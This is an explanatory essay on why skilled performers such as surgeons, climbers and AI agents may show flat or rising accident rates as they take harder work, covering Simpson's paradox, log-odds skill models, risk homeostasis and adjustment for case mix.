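# When experts take harder tasks: comparing skill and safety in people and AI agents

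## Skill, difficulty and risk per attempt

Risk per attempt is the share of attempts at a task, such as operations, climbs or flights, that end in a stated harm. It is a common measure of how safely someone works, and it is fair for comparing two people who do the same work. But skilled people often do harder work than beginners. A senior surgeon gets the patients other surgeons would rather not operate on. Climbers who have grown comfortable at one grade tend to try the next. A pilot qualified to fly on instruments can take off into cloud that keeps a newly licensed pilot on the ground. Because their skill and the difficulty of their work increase together, their accident rate may fall, stay flat or rise.

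AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, raise the same problem because people give them longer and more consequential tasks as they become more capable. An agent's raw accident rate, like a surgeon's, combines the effects of skill, caution and the tasks assigned. Separating these effects requires a few definitions.

### Hard tasks and high-stakes tasks

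Skill here means how unlikely someone is to fail at a task of a given difficulty. It is different from years of experience, since a surgeon can operate for thirty years but stop improving after the fifth. Task difficulty is how likely a performer of fixed skill is to fail at the task. To keep these definitions from being circular, difficulty is measured by the failure rate of one reference performer. For example, an operation's difficulty could be the rate at which an average newly qualified surgeon fails at it. Case mix is the spread of easy and hard tasks in someone's workload.

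Stakes are the size of the loss if an attempt fails. Expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the size of that loss, so it can be high because failure is likely, because failure would be terrible, or both. People often call an operation "difficult" when they mean it is dangerous, but climbers have had practical reasons to distinguish difficulty from danger more carefully.

*A brief explanation of UK traditional climbing grades*, a guide from the British Mountaineering Council (BMC), describes the two parts of a British climbing grade. The technical grade (4a, 4b, 4c, 5a and so on) rates the hardest single move on a route, regardless of how frightened the climber is. The adjectival grade, which runs from Easy through Very Severe and Hard Very Severe to E1, E2 and upwards, rates the whole route, including its seriousness, or roughly how badly a fall would end. A typical E1 has a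 hardest move of 5b. An E1 5c is therefore technically hard for its overall grade, and may have one difficult, well-protected move where a climber could easily fall but would probably come to little harm. An E3 5b may involve fairly easy climbing where a fall would end badly, or it may be a long, strenuous route with no single very hard move. The BMC advises looking at the rock to tell which.

Tying the knot that attaches a climber to the rope is a clear example of an easy task with high stakes. Beginners learn it on their first day. Lynn Hill, who has climbed routes as hard as E9, fell 25 metres into a tree at Buoux in France on 9 May 1989 because she had forgotten to tie in, according to Climbing History's *Lynn Hill*. She dislocated an elbow and broke a bone in her foot.

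In *Fall on Rock*, an accident report for the American Alpine Club, Chisnall (2016) mentions Hill's fall while describing a similar one in Québec. The climber had left only about two inches of rope beyond her knot. She said she did not feel like redoing it, had climbed on such knots before without trouble, and set off without a partner check. The knot came undone and she broke her heel. Chisnall suspects that distraction, fatigue or haste also contributed.

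She presumably knew how to tie the knot, so by her own account the accident is weak evidence about her skill. The failure was one of caution, the disposition to decline, prepare for, slow down or abandon a task because of its risk. Caution affects an accident record by changing both how carefully people do a task and which tasks they take on. Everyone refuses tasks whose chance of failure is above some level (their acceptance threshold), so a timid climber of modest ability can have a record with no accidents.

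### A novice and an expert with the same accident rate

Suppose that tasks are either easy or hard, with equal stakes, and that caution plays no part. A novice fails at 2% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. An expert fails at 1% and 5%, so the expert is half as likely to fail at either kind. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Failure rate, easy tasks | Failure rate, hard tasks | Easy and hard tasks in 100 | Expected failures in 100 |
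|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 10% | 90 and 10 | 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 |
| Expert | 1% | 5% | 55 and 45 | 0.55 + 2.25 = 2.8 |
| Expert with harder work | 1% | 5% | 20 and 80 | 0.2 + 4.0 = 4.2 |

The expert's accident rate rises by 0.4 percentage points for every ten additional hard tasks in 100, even though the expert's skill stays the same. With 45 hard tasks in 100, the expert's rate equals the novice's, at 2.8%. With 80, it is 4.2%, or 1.5 times the novice's, and anyone who saw only the two overall rates would conclude that the novice was safer.

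Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups. In the expert's tie with the novice, an association emerges, because the expert's advantage appears only when the tasks are split into easy and hard. In the 4.2% case, the association reverses. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed the effect by 1903, but the name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, whose example was also a tie. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered, yet treated patients recovered more often among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The treated group was mostly women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment.

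This can happen only under two conditions. The first is that the expert fails more often on hard tasks than the novice does on easy ones. An overall failure rate is an average of the rates on easy and hard tasks, so the expert's must fall between 1% and 5% and the novice's between 2% and 10%. Because these ranges overlap, the expert's overall rate can be higher than the novice's. If the expert failed at only 1.5% of hard tasks, the expert's overall rate would be lower whatever mix of tasks each took on.

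The other condition is that the case mix has to differ. If the expert took the novice's 90 easy and 10 hard tasks, the expert's rate would be 1.4%. If the novice took the expert's 55 easy and 45 hard tasks, the novice's rate would be 5.6%. On any shared workload, the expert's rate is half the novice's.

Simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found reversals in no more than about 3% of tables of randomly drawn figures. We can't assume they are as rare in surgery or climbing, where hard tasks tend to go to the people who are good at them rather than being assigned at random.

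There is usually a good reason to give experts the harder work. The novice and the expert in the first two rows do 200 tasks between them and can expect 5.6 failures in total. If they swapped workloads, they could expect 7, with 5.6 from the novice and 1.4 from the expert. Giving experts the hard work makes a hospital or an airline safer, but it also adds failures to the experts' own records.

### The kidney stone figures

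The standard real example comes from a study of 1,052 kidney stone patients in London hospitals, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986). Of these patients, 350 had open surgery and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small incision. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. The keyhole operation succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. The keyhole operation also cost less, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500.

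Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give the same results split by the size of the stone.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because three quarters of its patients had large stones, against 23% of the keyhole patients. Bottou's *Confounding* explains that doctors knew how big the stones were and tried to spare people a major operation unless the stone was very large. If all 700 patients had received each treatment in turn, at the success rates in the table, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of them and the keyhole operation in about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the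 actual overall rates.

Stone size is a confounder here because it influences both which treatment a patient got and how the treatment went, and so distorts the relation between the two. In *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Charig (1995) quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, who describe the paradox as an extreme example of confounding.

The split table is also open to doubt. Its figure for keyhole operations on large stones rests on 80 patients, and a gap of four points could easily be chance. There may also be other confounders, such as the availability of an experienced surgeon, which Bottou points out could have affected both the choice of treatment and its result. Nobody can tell from these figures whether adjusting for that would reverse the comparison again. "Success" meant getting rid of the stone and left out the complications of open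 surgery, so a doctor could accept every number in the table and still prefer the keyhole operation for a particular patient. These problems leave real doubt about which treatment was better, but they don't make the overall success rates of 83% and 78% a sound basis for choosing.

### Why counts are worse than rates

A raw count of accidents, unlike a rate per attempt, also depends on how much work a person does. If the expert did the same easy mix of tasks as the novice, the expert would fail at 1.4% of them and the novice at 2.8%. But if the expert did 400 tasks a year and the novice did 50, the expert would average 5.6 failures a year and the novice 1.4. The raw count would make the expert look four times as dangerous, although the expert is half as likely to fail at each task.

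Regulators face this problem with automated vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, collects crash reports from companies whose vehicles have driver-assistance or self-driving systems. When it released the data, it warned that they could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety because they were not adjusted for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how many miles those vehicles had driven. A company with a large fleet, or with better sensors for detecting its own crashes, would appear less safe. IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, has urged the agency to require companies to report miles travelled in a standard way.

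An injury rate depends on what the injuries are divided by. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* (2025) reports the same year's road injuries in the United States as 75 per 100 million miles driven, 729 per 100,000 people, 799 per 100,000 registered vehicles and 1,028 per 100,000 licensed drivers. The choice hardly matters for the country as a whole, but it can change which of two groups looks safer. If two drivers both have the average risk per mile, the one who drives 30,000 miles a year has three times the yearly risk of the one who drives 10,000, without being a worse driver.

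Even the best denominator corrects only for the amount of work, not for its difficulty. A mile on an empty motorway counts the same as a mile through a city at night, and an operation to remove a small stone counts the same as one to remove a large stone.

### Two questions

Sometimes a reader needs the overall rate rather than figures split by difficulty. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) shows that the paradox goes away once knowledge of the subject guides the analysis, and that this knowledge has to come from outside the table. The size of a kidney stone is set before a doctor chooses a treatment, but surgeons often get hard cases because they are good, so the difficulty of their cases is partly an effect of skill. The same numbers could come from either situation. The choice of rate also depends on what the reader wants to know, and people who quote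 accident rates usually want to know one of two things.

One question is who is safer on the same task. A patient choosing a surgeon for her own operation is asking this, since her condition will be the same whichever surgeon operates. The relevant measure is like-for-like risk, the risk each performer would have on identical work. Surgical statisticians approximate it by comparing the harms that occurred with those expected for the case mix. In the invented example, the expert's like-for-like risk is half the other performer's, whatever the workload.

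The other question is who causes less harm in the work they actually do. An insurer setting a surgeon's premium has to ask this, and so does anyone deciding how much damage to prepare for. The answer starts from the net risk, which is the risk each performer has on the tasks they really get or choose. The novice and the expert tie when 45 of the expert's 100 tasks are hard, and the expert does worse when 80 are. The answer also depends on the stakes. If a failure on an easy task did one unit of damage and a failure on a hard task did three, then at the tie, where both fail 2.8% of the time, the novice's 100 tasks would cause 4.8 units of damage and the expert's 7.3.

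## How harder tasks cancel greater skill

The novice and the expert who tie at 2.8% show that harder work can hide greater skill. But two kinds of task are too few to show how much harder the work must get before the expert's advantage disappears. Measuring that requires a scale that puts skill and difficulty in the same units. Exam designers have had one since 1960, when the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his work on test scores.

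### Skill and difficulty on one scale

Rasch's model uses odds instead of percentages. The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, so a 5% failure rate means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that fraction, here about −2.9. They are zero at a 50% failure rate, negative below it and positive above it. Subtracting five percentage points from a 2% failure rate would give an impossible negative rate. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum, so subtracting any amount of skill from them still gives a failure rate between 0% and 100%.

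For failures, the model is a subtraction:

log-odds of failure = difficulty − skill

Each additional unit of skill divides the odds of failure by about 2.7 (the number *e*), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies them by the same amount. When skill equals difficulty, the performer fails half the time. On this scale, the expert is about 0.7 units more skilled than the novice, and their hard tasks are about 1.7 units harder than their easy ones.

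If two people attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the gap between their log-odds equals the gap between their skills. A single number can then describe how much safer one of them is on any shared task. This assumes that each person is equally skilled at every kind of task, which is often untrue. A surgeon may be excellent at bowel operations but ordinary at hernia repairs, so no single number can describe their skill at both.

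AI researchers use the same subtraction to rate AI models and the questions in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ran models of widely differing ability up to 32 times on each question, then estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks, adding a number for how widely each benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. It acknowledges that a single number can't really capture what a model is capable of, but uses one for simplicity.

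### When difficulty rises with skill

Now suppose that difficulty rises by *b* units for each unit of skill. One more unit of skill takes 1 off the log-odds of failure, and the harder work adds *b* back, so the log-odds change by *b* − 1. Starting from a failure rate of 5%, the rates are:

| Rise in difficulty per unit of skill (*b*) | One unit more skill | Two units more | Three units more |
|---|---|---|---|
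| 0 (same work as before) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 19.1% |

The performer improves by the same amount in every row. When *b* is 0.5, the accident record improves half as much, measured in log-odds, and when *b* is 1.5, it gets steadily worse.

The failure rate stays flat only if *b* is exactly 1, so that difficulty always keeps pace with skill. Since *b* could take many other values, there ought to be a reason when a rate stays flat over a long record and a large gain in skill. A flat rate over a short record needs less explanation, because chance can hide a small change. A surgeon with a true failure rate of 5% would expect 10 failures in 200 operations and could easily have 7 or 13 by luck. With *b* at 0.9 or 1.1, three units of extra skill would move the rate only to 3.8% or 6.6%, about the same range as luck produces.

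The table also gives all of a performer's tasks the same difficulty. Suppose half are 1.5 units easier than the 5% task and half are 1.5 units harder. The performer then fails at 1.2% of the easier tasks and 19.1% of the harder ones, or about 10% overall, although the average difficulty hasn't changed. A few very hard cases can therefore raise an expert's accident rate a good deal without making the typical case harder.

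### When other people assign the work

Often someone else assigns the hard tasks to skilled people, as when a doctor refers a difficult patient to a senior surgeon. The value of *b* then depends on the rule that person uses to assign tasks.

A computerised adaptive test picks a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so the questions settle around the candidate's level. Strong and weak candidates therefore both get about half of them wrong. Here *b* is 1 by design, and a candidate's share of wrong answers is almost useless for comparing skill.

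Hospitals have no such program. Suppose a hospital has three surgeons, each one unit more skilled than the last, and three equal groups of patients, each 1.5 units more difficult than the last. Better surgeons get harder patients. If the least skilled surgeon fails with 5% of the easiest group, the middle surgeon fails with 8% of the next group and the most skilled with 12.5% of the hardest, so the hospital's overall failure rate is 8.5%. As with the novice and the expert, giving the harder patients to the better surgeons is still safer, because reversing the order would raise the overall rate to 20%.

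In that hospital *b* is 1.5 because the patient groups are 1.5 units apart and the surgeons are one unit apart. When a manager matches people to tasks in strict order, *b* is roughly the spread of difficulty divided by the spread of skill. It is about 1 only if the tasks differ in difficulty as much as the people differ in skill, so assignment alone gives no reason to expect a flat rate.

When a manager gives harder tasks to more skilled people, there are other ways to detect it. The manager acts on reputation and rank, so difficulty should jump at a promotion or a new qualification even if skill has been improving gradually. Where chance decides which surgeon gets which patient, as it might on an emergency rota, the better surgeon should have the lower failure rate.

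### Target risk

People who choose their own work might keep their risk at a steady level. Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk its members are willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. If he is right, the accident rate should stay flat as skill improves.

*Accident Models* (2011), an entry in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, compares the way people regulate risk to the way a thermostat regulates temperature. A driver compares how risky the road feels with the risk she will accept to arrive sooner. She speeds up if the road feels safer than that and slows down if it feels more dangerous. Better brakes or driving skills make the road feel safer only until she speeds up enough to cancel the gain. Only a change in the risk she accepts has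 a lasting effect, just as a house stays warmer only if someone turns up the thermostat.

According to the entry, average accident risk per unit of time is therefore independent of the operator's skill. In the log-odds model, this means *b* is 1 if each attempt takes the same time, but often the times differ. A driver who uses her extra skill to go 25% faster at the same hourly risk has 20% less risk per mile. A climber who uses it on routes that take twice as long has about twice the risk per climb. So even if Wilde's theory were exactly true, risk per attempt could rise or fall with skill.

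The entry gives many examples of people adjusting to safer conditions. German taxis with anti-lock brakes had as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers were less careful. On two-lane highways in New South Wales, cars went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to the right, serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend as drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared.

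Faster driving on wider lanes shows only that drivers gave back some of the safety they had gained. The taxis and the two countries are better evidence that people can give back all of it. But all these examples involve changes to vehicles, roads and traffic rules, not to drivers' skill, so the case for a *b* of 1 in skill rests on analogy.

The main objection to the theory is that drivers would need some way to measure the risk they are supposed to hold constant. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal from the insurers' institute IIHS, O'Neill and Williams ask how individual drivers could know the national accident rate, let alone steer towards it. Wilde had pointed out that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their earlier level. O'Neill and Williams reply that deaths per head fell by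 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% after that.

They do accept that people adjust to some changes. A driver feels better brakes every time she uses them, so she may well go faster. An airbag doesn't affect how a car drives, and she may not know it is there, so they would not expect it to change her driving. They find it inconceivable that many different adjustments by many different drivers would add up to exactly the old rate. In the terms used here, they would accept a *b* between 0 and 1 for changes that drivers can feel.

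The objection is strongest against the claim that a whole population returns to its old accident rate. It is weaker for a single climber, who can see how steep a rock face is and remember how often she has fallen from similar rock. But even she would find it hard to hold a very small risk constant. She would soon notice if she went from falling on one climb in twenty to one in ten, but she is unlikely to be able to tell from experience that her risk of dying has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000. Full compensation is therefore more plausible for frequent, minor failures than for rare disasters.

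Other evidence is mixed. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that people in a driving simulation more than offset a change in risk on some kinds of driving behaviour. If this carried over to real accidents, *b* would be above 1, but a simulation can't establish that. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American car safety standards had not reduced the overall toll, because people drove safer cars more aggressively. But *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of similar reasoning in HIV prevention, reports that later work proved his results wrong.

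The theory still has practical uses. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* describes a driver test based on it, in which people watch 24 traffic scenes and press a key at the point where they would no longer attempt a manoeuvre. The test relies only on the idea that drivers differ in how much risk they accept, which is much weaker than Wilde's claim about accident rates.

Another weakness of Wilde's theory is that the target level of risk can change. He says it depends on the benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour, so if accident rates fall, a supporter can always say that people now want less risk. Without a separate measure of the target, no accident rate could count against the theory.

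### Looking for a challenge

Some people take on harder tasks because easy ones bore them. *Risk homeostasis theory*, a post on the SafetyRisk blog, quotes Wilde on why racing drivers have more crashes and fines than other people on ordinary roads. For someone with their skill, he wrote, "driving like an average driver may be intolerably boring". His remark suggests a motive, but it is weak evidence that skill causes the crashes. People who love speed may be more likely to become racing drivers, in which case the love of speed would explain both their skill and their crashes.

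If challenge-seekers keep anything roughly steady, it is their chance of success. A climber might look for routes that she finishes on about half her attempts, so she will need harder routes as she improves. Her *b* for failing to finish is then 1. Her injury rate may still rise or fall, because it also depends on how well protected the harder routes are.

Making an activity safer without making it easier can distinguish a challenge-seeker from someone with a target risk. Suppose a climbing area gets better bolts for the rope. The challenge-seeker still chooses routes by how hard the moves are, so her injuries fall and stay down. A climber with a fixed target of risk moves on to bolder routes or takes less care, and her injuries gradually rise again. If an instructor assigns the routes, injuries fall until the instructor decides the students can try something more serious.

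### Stakes

The argument so far doesn't depend on how bad a failure would be. A crane operator who has proved reliable over an empty building site may next lift the same steel beams over a busy street. If the operator still fails at 5% of lifts but each failure costs £10,000 instead of £1,000, the expected harm per lift is ten times as high.

Expected harm can also rise while the failure rate falls. With *b* at 0.5, one unit of extra skill lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3.1%, but if the stakes rise tenfold, expected harm is about six times as high as before. Keeping expected harm level would require a failure rate of 0.5%, which takes about 2.3 units of extra skill even if difficulty doesn't increase. So if people kept expected harm steady as they moved to higher-stakes work, their failure rate would fall, and a flat rate would be a sign that expected harm had risen.

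### Whether to adjust for difficulty

Researchers who want to know how skill affects risk usually adjust for difficulty, either by comparing only tasks of the same difficulty or by using a statistical method that does roughly the same thing. Whether they should depends on where the difficulty comes from, for reasons Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Adjusting for a confounder, such as the size of the kidney stones, removes a bias. But adjusting for a mediator, a factor on the path from the cause to the outcome, blocks part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

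When greater skill leads to harder tasks, difficulty mediates the effect of skill on failure. Each unit of skill directly lowers the log-odds of failure by 1, but also raises them by *b* through the harder tasks. Like-for-like risk holds difficulty fixed, so it includes only the direct effect of −1. The effect on net risk is *b* − 1, because net risk also includes the change in difficulty.

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 operations a year with a failure rate of 5%, and is considering a course that would raise its surgeons' skill by one unit. Doctors in the region would hear about the course and send harder patients, with *b* at 1.5. The expected failures per 1,000 operations are:

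| | Patients as before | Patients 1.5 units harder |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons without the course | 50 | 191 |
| Surgeons with the course | 19 | 80 |

A patient choosing between a surgeon who has taken the course and one who hasn't needs the like-for-like figure, found by reading down a column. The course cuts her risk by more than half, whichever kind of patient she is. The hospital's finance director, who has to set aside money for compensation, needs the net figure. She should expect failures to rise from 50 to 80 because the trained surgeons will be operating on harder patients. An analyst who adjusted for difficulty would predict 19, less than a quarter of the real number, because the adjustment assumes the same mix of patients as before the course.

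The director needs more than either figure to decide whether to pay for the course. The rise from 50 to 80 failures doesn't by itself count against it, because surgeons without the course would have failed with 191 of the same harder patients. If the hospital has swapped patients with another whose surgeons haven't taken the course, total failures across the two fall from 241 to 130. If the harder patients would otherwise have had no operation, the 80 failures are new, and the director has to weigh them against the 920 successes and what the illness would have done without surgery. She could also pay for the course and refuse the harder patients. Then 19 would be the right forecast, because greater skill would no longer bring harder patients.

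Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an effect when the mediator works against the other paths. Epidemiologists often describe this adjustment as a fairly safe mistake that makes an effect look smaller than it is. In the paper's simulated example, more education raised women's risk of breast cancer by two percentage points overall. Educated women smoked less, which offset most of the increase from other causes. When the researchers adjusted for smoking, the estimated increase rose to 13 points.

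Skill and difficulty have opposing effects in the same way. If *b* is 0.5, the adjusted effect of skill on the log-odds (−1) is twice the net effect (−0.5). If *b* is 1, the adjusted effect is still a large benefit, but the net effect is zero. If *b* is 1.5, the net effect is harmful (+0.5), so the adjusted effect has the wrong sign. It is easy to mistake the adjusted effect for the net effect when adjustment is a habit. In a review cited by Smit and colleagues, about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors adjusted each factor for all the others, regardless of which caused which.

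Even the like-for-like figure can be biased if something other than skill both attracts hard cases and affects their outcomes. A good intensive care unit, for example, may attract very sick patients and save some who would die elsewhere. A mediocre surgeon with many hard cases probably works at a hospital with such a unit, whereas an excellent surgeon may get them because of her own reputation. An analyst who compares the two on equally hard cases but ignores the unit will credit the mediocre surgeon with lives the unit saved. The analyst will then underestimate the gap in skill, an error epidemiologists call collider bias.

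### When difficulty comes from somewhere else

A large teaching hospital may both train better surgeons and receive sicker patients because it is large. Neither causes the other, so if one of its surgeons improved, her patients would be just as sick as before.

Suppose surgeons at the large hospital are one unit more skilled than those at the small one, but their patients are 1.5 units more difficult. The large hospital's failure rate is 8% and the small hospital's is 5%. These rates are the same as in the training example, but they have a different meaning here. If the small hospital trained its surgeons to the higher standard, the difficulty of its patients would not change, and its failure rate would fall to 1.9%. The adjusted figure is therefore the right one for both the finance director's question and the patient's, and the unadjusted comparison would mislead them both.

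The confounder here is the hospital's size. An analyst can control for it by comparing surgeons within the same hospital. Comparing equally sick patients also works if sickness is the only other way the hospital's size affects the result. Cinelli and colleagues explain that adjusting for a variable can block the misleading path even if that variable isn't the common cause. If the large hospital also has better nurses, adjusting for sickness isn't enough.

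Real hospitals probably have both patterns at once. Ambulances bring sicker patients to the large hospital, and the head of surgery there gives the worst cases to the best surgeons. Comparing surgeons within one hospital removes the effect of the ambulances but keeps the effect of the head of surgery's assignments, which is right for measuring net risk. To measure like-for-like risk, the analyst also has to adjust for the difficulty of each surgeon's cases.

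### Confounding by indication

Doctors call the most familiar version of this problem confounding by indication. An indication is the reason for giving a treatment, and the confounding arises when that reason, rather than the treatment, causes the outcome. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* describes a study in which children who had taken paracetamol were more likely to develop asthma later. Children take paracetamol for fevers and infections, and the asthma may be linked to those illnesses rather than to the drug. The kidney stone figures were another example.

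The bias can make a good treatment look worse or better than it is. If people in poor health are more likely to get a flu vaccine, more vaccinated people will die of other causes and the vaccine will seem less useful. It will seem more useful if healthy people are more likely to get it. Catalog of Bias describes a review of 23 flu vaccine studies that found some form of confounding by indication in 17 of them. In the 12 studies that reported deaths from all causes, adjusting for differences such as age and other illnesses increased the vaccine's estimated benefit by 12%.

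Doctors send difficult patients to senior surgeons. To estimate how a change of surgeon would affect a patient, we need to adjust for the patient's difficulty, because it was there before anyone chose the surgeon and so confounds the comparison. We don't adjust for difficulty when estimating how a gain in skill would affect a surgeon's record, because she gets harder patients partly as a result of having become good, which makes difficulty a mediator.

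*Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) points out that this is in theory ordinary confounding, but that it is unusually hard to remove because a doctor's reasons are complex and particular to each patient. A surgeon may see that a man is frail and send him to a senior colleague without writing down why. An analyst with only the hospital's records can't adjust for what the surgeon saw.

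## Surgeons and the patients they treat

When doctors send their frailest patients to the best surgeons, *b*, the rise in difficulty for each unit of skill, is above zero. It is less clear how often this happens in real hospitals. Some researchers have found that better surgeons take riskier patients, some the reverse, and some no pattern. They disagree partly because few could measure skill. Most instead used a surgeon's years in practice or number of operations per year.

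### Surgeons with the best results

New York State publishes the death rates of individual heart surgeons' patients, which gives surgeons a reason to avoid patients who are likely to die. In a survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of the surgeons said they would be less likely to take a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient whose result would not be published.

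In 2008, Laurent Glance and colleagues tested whether the best surgeons were avoiding high-risk patients. *Cardiac surgeons are not reluctant to treat high-risk cardiac patients* summarises their study. It covered 51,750 patients whose hospital stays for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery in the heart, ended between 1997 and 1999. A total of 189 surgeons at 33 hospitals operated on these patients, 2.2% of whom died.

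The researchers estimated each patient's risk of death from 30 factors, such as other diseases and earlier heart surgery. They rated each surgeon by the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), which divides the surgeon's actual patient deaths by the deaths an average surgeon would have had with the same patients. For every 10 percentage points of additional patient risk, the surgeon's ratio was 0.034 lower, so sicker patients tended to have better surgeons. This was also true within single hospitals, so it was not only because sicker patients went to better hospitals.

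The benefit to any one patient is small. If a patient with a 5% risk has a surgeon with a ratio of 1, a patient with a 15% risk would typically have a surgeon with a ratio of 0.966. That surgeon would lower the risk from 15% to about 14.5%.

Even so, *b* may not be small, because Glance's figure is how much better the surgeon is when the patient is sicker, whereas *b* is how much sicker the patients are when the surgeon is better. Patients differ in risk far more than surgeons differ in skill, so *b* can be much larger than Glance's figure. On the log-odds scale, a rise in risk from 5% to 15% is 1.2 units of difficulty, and a ratio lower by 0.034 is about 0.035 units of skill. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of spread, were one unit for patients' difficulty and 0.3 for surgeons' skill. Then *b* would be about 0.3, and roughly 70% of better surgeons' advantage would still show in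 their raw death rates. These two spreads are invented but not unreasonable.

A more serious problem is that the same risk model is used to rate both the patients and the surgeons. If it predicts too many deaths among very sick patients, any surgeon who operates on a lot of them will look better than they are. Suppose two equally good surgeons each have 200 patients. The model correctly predicts that 2% of ordinary patients will die, but it predicts 20% for very sick patients when only 15% die. A surgeon with 10 very sick patients can expect 5.3 deaths against a prediction of 5.8, a ratio of 0.91. A surgeon with 50 can expect 10.5 against 13, a ratio of 0.81. Across the 400 patients, the surgeon's ratio would be about 0.023 lower for every 10 points of predicted risk. That is two thirds of what Glance and colleagues found, even though the two surgeons are equally skilled. If the model instead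 predicted too few deaths among very sick patients, the error would hide a real pattern.

Comparisons that adjust for risk scores probably make choosy surgeons look more skilled than they are. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* reports that one heart unit turned down 12.8% of the patients other doctors referred to it, two thirds of them because surgery was too risky. The surgeons also refused many patients with low risk scores, so they must have been relying on things the score left out. Patients they accepted despite a high score were therefore probably fitter than the score suggested. A model fitted to patients who had operations allows for this on average, but not for one surgeon being choosier than another.

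Glance's result is still the best evidence that better surgeons take riskier patients, because it is the only one here that rates surgeons by something close to skill. The researchers could not explain how sicker patients ended up with better surgeons.

### Years in practice

*Association Among Surgeon Experience, Patient Risk, and Outcomes* (Han, Bojko and colleagues, 2021) examined 7,652 bypass operations at one centre between 2002 and 2018, divided into four groups by how long ago the surgeon had finished training.

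| Surgeon's years since training | Median predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 1.35% |
| 6 to 11.5 | 1.55% |
| 11.5 to 16.6 | 1.78% |
| 16.6 to 32 | 1.19% |

The rise from 1.35% to 1.78% is about 0.28 units of difficulty. A surgeon whose patients changed in this way would have to cut the odds of death for any given patient by about a quarter to keep her death rate level. Later in her career, her patients' predicted risk would fall by a third, so her record would get better even if she stopped improving. The groups overlap a good deal, though. Half of the newest surgeons' patients had risks between 0.7% and 2.8%, a range that includes all four medians.

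In the highest-risk quarter of patients, those with more experienced surgeons lived longer, but in the lowest-risk quarter, long-term survival was about the same regardless of the surgeon's experience. Skill may matter more in hard cases, or low-risk patients may die of the operation so rarely that differences between surgeons are hard to detect. Either way, although experience seems to have mattered most for the sickest patients, the most experienced surgeons at this centre treated the healthiest ones.

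A similar curve appears in general surgery. Guidry, Newhook and colleagues (2016), in *Observations on surgeons' case selection, morbidity, and mortality following board certification*, used national data to estimate the risk of 18,688 operations at a single hospital. Patients' risk rose with the surgeon's experience until about 15 years after certification, then fell for the rest of the surgeon's career. After the researchers adjusted for risk, years of experience made no difference to mortality, although surgeons with more than 25 years had fewer complications.

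Guidry and colleagues describe this as surgeons selecting their patients, and mention an earlier survey in which surgeons reported less complex cases over time. Senior surgeons may well be able to give up operations that run late into the night. But hospital records show only who operated on whom, and the same curve would appear if referring doctors began to prefer younger surgeons, or if surgeons who trained in the 1970s had always done simpler work.

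The curve is harder to find across whole states. In a comparison of 336 surgeons and 43,604 operations in New York and California, the expected death rate of bypass patients was about the same regardless of their surgeon's years in practice. The reported result comes from fitting a straight line, which would also be nearly flat for Han's four medians because the late fall cancels the earlier rise. However, the researchers also fitted a flexible curve, which should have shown a hump as large as Han's. The hump may reflect how particular hospitals divide patients among surgeons, and disappear when many hospitals are averaged.

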